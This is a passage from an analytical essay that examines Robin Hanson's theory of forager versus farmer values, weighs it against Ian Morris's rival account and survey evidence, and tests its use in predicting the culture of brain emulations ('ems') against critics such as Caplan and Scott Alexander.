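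A correlation across countries can't settle whether wealth itself undoes farmer values, because rich countries also have more schooling, larger markets and better protection against crime, illness and old age. Schools may encourage independent thought, and markets may make people less dependent on their relatives. Pensions and working courts could reduce fear even if incomes stayed the same. Researchers would need cases in which one of these factors changed without the others. Khan's Saudi example is one such case, and it counts against Hanson's theory because oil money paid for stricter rules.

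*Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?* (Dong, Lucifora and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study in which Brandt and colleagues used the same survey to check the role of fear more directly. They compared political views with worries about threats such as violence, poverty and surveillance, using 60,378 responses from 56 countries. Worry about six kinds of threat was associated with right-wing views and worry about nine with left-wing views, though the pattern varied from country to country. What people fear seems to matter, as well as how afraid they are.

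### Rich people in farming societies

Comparisons within the farming era avoid some of these problems, since nobody then had mass schooling or modern medicine. In *Rome As Semi-Foragers*, Hanson argued that an "almost" industrial revolution around 500 BC made Greek and Roman elites rich, and that they returned to more forager-like ways. They drank more, enjoyed more art, had fewer children and gave feelings a larger place in marriage. He sees Greek and Roman monogamy as a stage halfway between farmer and forager marriage. Richer farmers could in effect buy several wives and expect lifelong commitment, while foragers stayed together mainly because they felt like it. In *The Age of Em* he makes a similar claim about rich farming elites in general, who tended to live near cities.

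The Roman evidence is thin. Hanson relied on a popular summary that he admitted was exaggerated. It lists democracy among the features of Rome in the first century BC, when the Republic was collapsing into one-man rule. Another passage he quoted connects the rise of monogamy in Greece with the growth of slavery, which he lists as a farmer trait. Stoicism, one of the ascetic traditions that Baumard and colleagues studied, also arose in this newly prosperous Mediterranean, where some wealthy Greeks and Romans chose pleasure and others chose self-denial.

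These elites also had power. A landlord could ignore village opinion because the villagers depended on him, even if he was poorer than an office worker today. When everyone gets richer together, nobody gains that kind of protection from their neighbors' opinion. The elites may have behaved as Hanson says, but that doesn't show that wealth has the same effect when everyone has it.

### The exception at work

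Modern workers put up with treatment that Hanson thinks farmers would have refused. In *School Is To Submit* (2016), he points out that most farmers decided for themselves how to do their work. Bosses give industrial workers detailed instructions, correct their mistakes and rank them against their colleagues. When firms bring rich-country methods and equipment to poor countries, he says, workers there often arrive late and hate direct orders.

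In the earlier *Self-Control Is Slavery*, Hanson quoted an estimate by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slave farms in the American South, which organized work somewhat like an assembly line, were 28% more productive than free farms in the South and 40% more than those in the North. He argued that free farmers were too proud to work this way, even for a large gain. Other historians have disputed the figures.

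Hanson thinks schools later overcame this pride. People resist anyone who tries to dominate them, but eagerly copy those they admire. Students therefore learn from prestigious teachers to turn up on time, follow unclear instructions and accept public ranking, and they are used to this by the time they start a job.

If fear alone kept people obedient, rich workers should be less obedient than poor ones. Hanson avoids this conclusion by saying that people keep whatever habits their high incomes depend on. But this adds a second rule, that values follow what the economy rewards. With both rules, he can explain almost any trait after the fact, unless he says beforehand which habits production requires. A rich society can also teach obedience without fear if schools work through admiration.

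### Morris's rival theory

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris explains values entirely by what the economy rewards, arguing that each way of capturing energy favors different ones. A farming society that kept the foragers' dislike of rank would lose to a neighbor whose people obeyed a king and could field a larger army. Once societies industrialized, any that kept the farmers' rigid ranks would waste most of their people's talents and fall behind freer ones. Morris thinks farmers accepted hierarchy because it made sense in the world they lived in, not because elites tricked them.

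Hanson thinks modern people are returning to something natural, but Morris thinks they have adopted values that suit a fossil-fuel economy and that any likeness to foragers is partial. Violence is his clearest example of a difference. He puts the chance of a violent death at about 10% among foragers, 5% in farming societies and under 1% today, although the figure for foragers is as uncertain as the others in that dispute.

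Hanson and Morris make different predictions for cases where wealth changes but the way people make a living does not. Suppose an industrial country became poor for a generation but kept its factories and schools. Hanson would expect religion, conformity and deference to return. Morris would expect people to keep their industrial values, because industry would still reward those values. Rich landowners in a farming society are the reverse case. Hanson expects them to become more like foragers, while Morris gives no reason why they should. Hanson's account of Rome would count in his favor if better evidence supported it. Obedient office workers fit Morris's theory more easily. An em economy would combine poverty with a new way of making a living, so what one should expect there depends on which theory is right.

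### How safe people need to feel

Hanson reworked his theory in August 2017, in *Forager v Farmer, Elaborated*. He started from Boehm's picture of bands that settled disputes through whole-group discussion, an arrangement Hanson called a "talky collective". In his account, people relied on these discussions when they felt safe, and became more playful, expressive and tolerant of disagreement. When famine, enemies or a bully threatened them, they fell back on older primate habits. They relied on strength and personal allies, and demanded more conformity as a sign of loyalty.

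In this version, people differ in how safe they must feel before they trust the whole group to deal with a problem. Good talkers and people who don't scare easily switch to group discussion sooner. So do physically weaker people, who gain more from collective decisions. Hanson thinks this difference is the main one between left and right in large-scale politics.

Hanson's revision offers a reason why people of equal wealth disagree, which the first version mostly lacked. In 2010, he argued that farming culture had to push conformity onto reluctant foragers. By 2017, he thought foragers already turned naturally to conformity and toughness when they felt threatened, and that farmers did so more often because they faced more war and disease and lived in groups too large for everyone to talk things over. His explanation no longer includes moralizing gods, and it mentions hard work only briefly.

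The evidence that fear moves people to the right is mixed. Hanson still listed startling easily among the traits of the right three years before Bakker and colleagues published their replication. Dong and colleagues found support for a link between conservatism and sensitivity to threat in 11 of the 19 studies they reviewed, and judged it modest. They also describe experiments by Eadeh and Chang in which threats involving health care, pollution and finance made people more favorable to liberal policies. Hanson's revision predicts instead that threatened people will trust collective solutions less.

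In the 2017 version, safety also matters more than income. The two usually rise together, but a rich country at war might become more farmer-like, and a poor community that felt safe from hunger, enemies and bullies might keep settling its affairs by discussion.

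## From the dreamtime to farmer-like ems

Hanson's forecast for ems depends on his claim that the wealth which loosened farmer ways will not last. He argued this in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a year before his posts on foragers and farmers.

### Why wealth breeds delusion

Hanson took the essay's title from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which the events of the "dreamtime" establish a society's values and laws. He thinks our distant descendants will remember the present as the time when people were most able to believe "crazy non-adaptive things" and act on them.

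Wealth cushions mistakes, so rich people can live long and happily while acting on beliefs that would have ruined their ancestors. Fast change also leaves people with habits that once worked but no longer fit. Hanson's main example is showing off. He thinks humans evolved to advertise their loyalty and abilities without knowing it, and to do so more in good times because allies and a good reputation, unlike most physical goods, last until bad times. To people built this way, the modern era looks like one long good time, so they spend heavily on things like medicine and schooling, which he thinks often do little for health or productivity. Foragers had similar illusions, but these rarely hurt them because their world changed slowly. They also heard stories and music only occasionally, while people today spend hours a day with entertainment and arguments made by experts in persuasion.

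Hanson considers small families the clearest sign that modern behavior is not adaptive, because rich people could raise many more children than they do. He counts both false beliefs and non-adaptive values as "delusions", but only the beliefs can be errors, so a couple who want two children and have two have made no factual mistake. If small families are non-adaptive, there is reason to expect them to become rarer, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to want more children.

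### Why he thinks poverty must return

Hanson supports this with a calculation that assumes income doubles only once a century, far more slowly than the world economy grows now. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so income would grow by a factor of 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to supply about 10^2,940 times the total starting income, which seems impossible. The growth factor would exceed the number of atoms after about 23,000 years.

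In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives nearly the same figure, 10^3,000, for a million years of growth at the rates of the last century. This is far too low, since an economy that doubled every 15 years would grow by a factor of about 10^20,000, but the larger figure strengthens his point.

The calculation shows that growth must nearly stop, but people could stay rich if population stopped growing too. Hanson argues that it may not, because some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community with large families, grow much faster than their neighbors even in rich countries. If some groups keep doing this, they will eventually make up most of the population and outgrow the economy, and income per person will fall to near subsistence. Hanson still expects these descendants to be "basically happy."

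This step requires some group to keep favoring large families for a very long time. Even a tiny group could be enough over a million years, so the argument is stronger for the distant future than for the next few centuries.

One reader of the essay doubted that people would stay free to have as many children as they liked, because rulers would restrict reproduction once it caused them problems. Hanson allows for this exception, but argues in the book that the world would have to control almost all reproduction and enforce the rules everywhere. Partial limits would favor whoever was best at evading them, and letting powerful people have more children would favor whoever was best at gaining power. He thinks coordination on this scale is far beyond us for now.

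In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson looked back at the essay and decided that the subject of delusions had distracted him. He had noticed that cultures were becoming less varied and facing less pressure to adapt, but he had missed that they were also changing faster from within, and he hadn't thought much about how painful it might be to restore the pressure. He now calls the problem "cultural drift". In a passage quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says he thinks cultures stay adaptive only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with change. In another, quoted on Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures now hardly ever die, so the main pressure on them comes from differences in fertility, which take centuries to have an effect.

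### What ems would earn

Ems would reach poverty much sooner, because copying an adult worker takes far less time than raising a child. If an em produces more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the labor supply and lowers wages, until another copy would barely pay for itself. A clan with a rare skill might refuse to be copied and hold out for higher wages, but this fails once enough rival clans can do the job. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 competing humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds are available, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

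A factor of four is a wide range. An em that earned four times its running costs could save most of its pay, while one that earned 1% more than its costs could save almost nothing. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey asked whether Hanson meant 1% above subsistence or 50%. A commenter under the review, evidently Hanson, guessed that 10% is typical. McCluskey also suggested that one could just as well describe ems as rich people with high living expenses, since they live in comfort and beauty that few humans can afford.

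### What ems would value

In the book's early chapter on past eras, Hanson suggests values could change because ems would have to do many things that foragers would find strange, and because their incomes would be close to subsistence. He concludes that the em era "may reverse" the recent trend toward forager values, and that ems "may have more farmer-like conservative values". His later chapter on culture gives the full list of predicted changes, which includes more honor, order and religion, and less sharing and leisure. That chapter's summary states the prediction without "may".

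Hanson explained the exception for sex in *Forager, Farmer Morals*. He expects ems to be fairly liberal about sex because they don't need it to reproduce, so it would matter only as a possible waste of time. They would be strict about keeping promises, obeying the boss and not stealing. They might also feel something like disgust at acts that risked a computer virus or the theft of a mind, and more loyalty to their clan than farmers felt to theirs.

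Hanson describes farmer morality as mainly a struggle within the person. In his account, foragers did wrong by bragging or refusing to share, which hurt the group. Farmers also had to resist laziness, rich food and other pleasures that could ruin them. Hanson thinks that if our descendants become poor again, they will probably need strong norms to resist such temptations. For sex, however, he asks whether strict norms would be useful to ems, not whether poor people in the past were strict. This is close to Morris's view that values follow what the economy rewards.

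### Reusing the tools of farming

In his 2010 Overcoming Bias post *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson had made a different case for farmer values. He argued that the methods farming used to change people might work again on ems. Ems could keep farmers' stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control while dropping their love of land and sexual monogamy. He suggested "Onward Christian robots" as a motto for this outlook and thought religion might help ems accept deletion.

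A reader objected, without giving evidence, that religious people accept death less readily than the stereotype suggests, and that a religious em might fear eternal damnation. The effect of religion does depend on its doctrine. Ems might accept deletion more easily if their faith promised every copy a place in heaven, but find it terrifying if they believed each copy had a soul to be judged. Hanson acknowledges in his book that traditional religions would need to clarify what they teach about the death and sins of copies.

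Replying to another reader, Hanson wrote that em culture could have "a mix of forager or farmer origins". This answer is sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to test because a mixed result would also fit it.

The book has a simpler explanation of why ems would accept deletion. Most ems would be "spurs", copies made for a task of a few hours and then ended or retired. An em deciding whether to end a spur would ask whether it wanted to remember the task, not whether it should die. People who could not think this way would make poor spurs, so employers would copy other people instead. Ems might then accept deletion even without religion.

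### Would poverty have the same effect on ems?

Hanson's own claims raise some problems for this step. In the 2009 essay, he expected our poor and well-adapted descendants to have much in common with "our distant hunting ancestors", but in the book's summary he says that becoming adaptive and poor will move people back toward farmer culture. Poverty and adaptation can't explain the difference between these predictions, because foragers and farmers were both poor and well adapted.

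Hanson can reasonably answer that ems, like farmers, would have to behave unnaturally. But this means em society would first have to develop strong norms of its own, which poverty would then make more effective.

In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson argues that ems' values would have time to change this way. The em era might last only a year or two on the calendar, but a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human and experience it as thousands of years. He points out that industrial values took only a few centuries to develop.

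But ems would also have long careers. Hanson expects most to have a subjective age between 50 and a few hundred years, and he expects their minds to become less flexible with experience. He expects the first scans to be of people in mid-career, who would mostly have grown up in an industrial world. If Inglehart is right that people form their basic values when young, these ems would bring the values of their human childhoods with them, and there would be few em children to replace them. Em culture could still change if employers copied the ems who fitted in best, but it would change through selection among existing people, not because poverty had changed their values.

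Fear also seems to be a weak way to enforce norms among ems. In Hanson's theory, farmers obeyed norms because breaking them could mean hunger or death. Ems would feel no intense hunger, cold or pain, and would fear the death of a particular copy much less than we fear our own death.

Ems could also survive failure by running more slowly. In his review of the book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander supposed that a year at normal speed costs $100. An em with $10 in savings could then run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings would cover indefinitely. The em would avoid the starvation that a farmer who lost everything might face, though a war could still destroy its hardware.

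Ems might fear other things, such as having a copy stolen and tortured, or damaging their clan's reputation and no longer being copied. These fears could support strict norms about security and honesty, but they give ems little reason to value religion or avoid travel.

### Selection without the theory

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medalists or heads of state. He thinks productive people today tend to be religious, married, gritty and conscientious, so ems would tend to be too. This reason to expect hardworking, religious ems doesn't depend on the farmer theory, and it would apply even if ems were well paid.

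His book offers separate grounds for most of the other predictions as well:

| Predicted change in values | Separate reason in *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|
| More honor and order | Clans are legally liable for their members and protect a shared reputation |
| More hierarchy, less consensus | Faster ems have higher status, and fast leaders can manage more |
| Less sharing | Individual wages are nearly equal, and redistribution between clans could take from poorer individuals |
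| Less travel | Physical journeys seem very slow to fast ems, who can meet in virtual reality |
| Less variety | Stronger competition favors simple, functional products |

These reasons concern behavior and institutions more than values. An em might travel little and still want to travel more. The forager and farmer theory adds the claim that ems would come to approve of such lives.

Elsewhere in the chapter on culture, Hanson writes that it is unclear from productivity alone whether ems would be more or less tolerant of inequality. The prediction that ems would accept hierarchy therefore depends more on the forager and farmer theory than does the prediction that they would work hard.

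In the same chapter, Hanson expects ems to take a "loose" attitude to social norms, because countries have moved that way during the industrial era and he thinks it suits a modern economy. The psychologist Michele Gelfand, speaking to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024), said that tight cultures have strict rules and reliable punishments, while loose ones have weaker rules. Hanson's prediction fits badly with the rest of the chapter, because conformity is one of the main farmer-like values and in his theory social pressure affects poor people more.

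Gelfand's work suggests that em culture would be tight. According to *Rule Makers, Rule Breakers by Michele Gelfand*, a reader's summary of her book, tight cultures tend to arise where people live close together, run short of resources and face invasion. Em cities would be extremely dense, and ems would have little to spare. But Gelfand listed Singapore and Japan among the tight countries in Discover's *Loose vs. tight societies*, so rich countries can also be tight. Hanson might reconcile his predictions by saying that ems would be strict about work and relaxed about everything else, but then "farmer-like" would describe only part of em culture.

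### What the reviewers said

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. He argued that rich people and societies are more socially liberal but more economically conservative. Hanson replied that he had meant the well-documented differences between rich and poor nations and had explained what kind of conservatism he meant. This answers most of Caplan's objection, but not the part about economic views. If Caplan is right about those, poor ems might want more redistribution, whereas Hanson predicts they would value sharing less.

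Caplan also argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Later, on Econlib, he tested five random pages of the book and added that such ems would own nothing, form no clans and identify with their owners' interests. They would work hard and obey, but they might have little reason to value honor or clan loyalty. Hanson's picture depends on ems being free enough to have a society of their own.

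Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about using fear to motivate ems. Caplan asked why owners would not threaten ems with pain or death, as Stalin had threatened his nuclear scientists. In their second exchange on Econlib, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, and that they do not motivate the most productive people today. Caplan replied that those people are free to quit their jobs.

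If Hanson is right, ems would do their best work without fear, so fear would explain less of their values in his account. Ems might be as frightened as any farmer if Caplan is right, but they would fear their owners rather than gods or gossip. These points make the comparison with farmers less natural, but they don't refute Hanson, because a society could still use fear to enforce rules outside work.

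Alexander worried that employers would not need values at all. Hanson allows for small adjustments to em minds, and Alexander expected these to include the equivalent of powerful stimulants without the side effects. An em whose mind wandered would get a higher dose. Alexander also suggested that bosses might control their workers' reward centers. Religion and honor helped farmers resist temptation, but an em that felt no temptation would not need them.

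In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander "leans forager" in valuing leisure over work. He also argued that competition would repair and reuse human habits rather than discard them, because breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships. This is a good reason to expect early ems to remain recognizably human. But it applies only to useful habits, and some of those, such as breaks and daydreaming, sound more like a forager's than a farmer's.

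Other reviewers doubted that ems would adapt to being copied and ended. Steven Poole argued in *The Guardian* that the first ems would have ordinary human minds and might see destroying an original as murder. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* said that ending copies could be a huge source of conflict. Hanson replied to Poole that old values have always given way when they clashed with the key activities of a new era. He also expects enough people to volunteer for scanning, because individuals differ so much. His reply is persuasive about who would become an em, but it again relies on selection.

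### If other AI comes first

The book assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. Otherwise, demand for ems would not last long. Alexander reports that Hanson relied on informal conversations with AI experts, who said their own fields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that AI researchers in surveys expected human-level AI within 50 years, sooner than the century or so that Hanson allowed for ems. Calum Chace called Hanson's view dogmatic. Hanson answered in *Chace on Age of Em* that it was no more dogmatic than the opposite guess.

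Events so far support the critics. By late 2026, AI systems were doing expert work in programming and mathematics, while ems still did not exist. A forecast that readers debated on Astral Codex Ten that year gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. There is no agreed measure of "halfway to human level", but Hanson's condition now looks unlikely to hold by almost any measure.

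Ems could still come later. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that ordinary software has an advantage over human minds partly because computer hardware keeps improving and brains do not, and that emulation would remove this advantage. But if other AI could do the same work for less than an em's hardware costs, employers would have no reason to make the copies that the economy he describes depends on.

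Hanson was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, at a Foresight event in Puerto Rico. His writing on cultural drift gives other kinds of AI a larger role. In one post, he called himself "a bit more optimistic" about solving cultural drift if either ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before our civilization falls. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he argues that capitalism could push AIs to develop adaptive cultures of their own. He thinks people might prevent this if they love AIs enough to shelter them from competition or fear them enough to bind them by law to human culture.

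Competition might make these AI cultures adaptive without making them farmer-like. In Hanson's theory, farmers needed religion and honor because their minds had evolved for foraging. An em would inherit such a mind from the person it copies, but other AIs might not have one. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect poverty to make them farmer-like.
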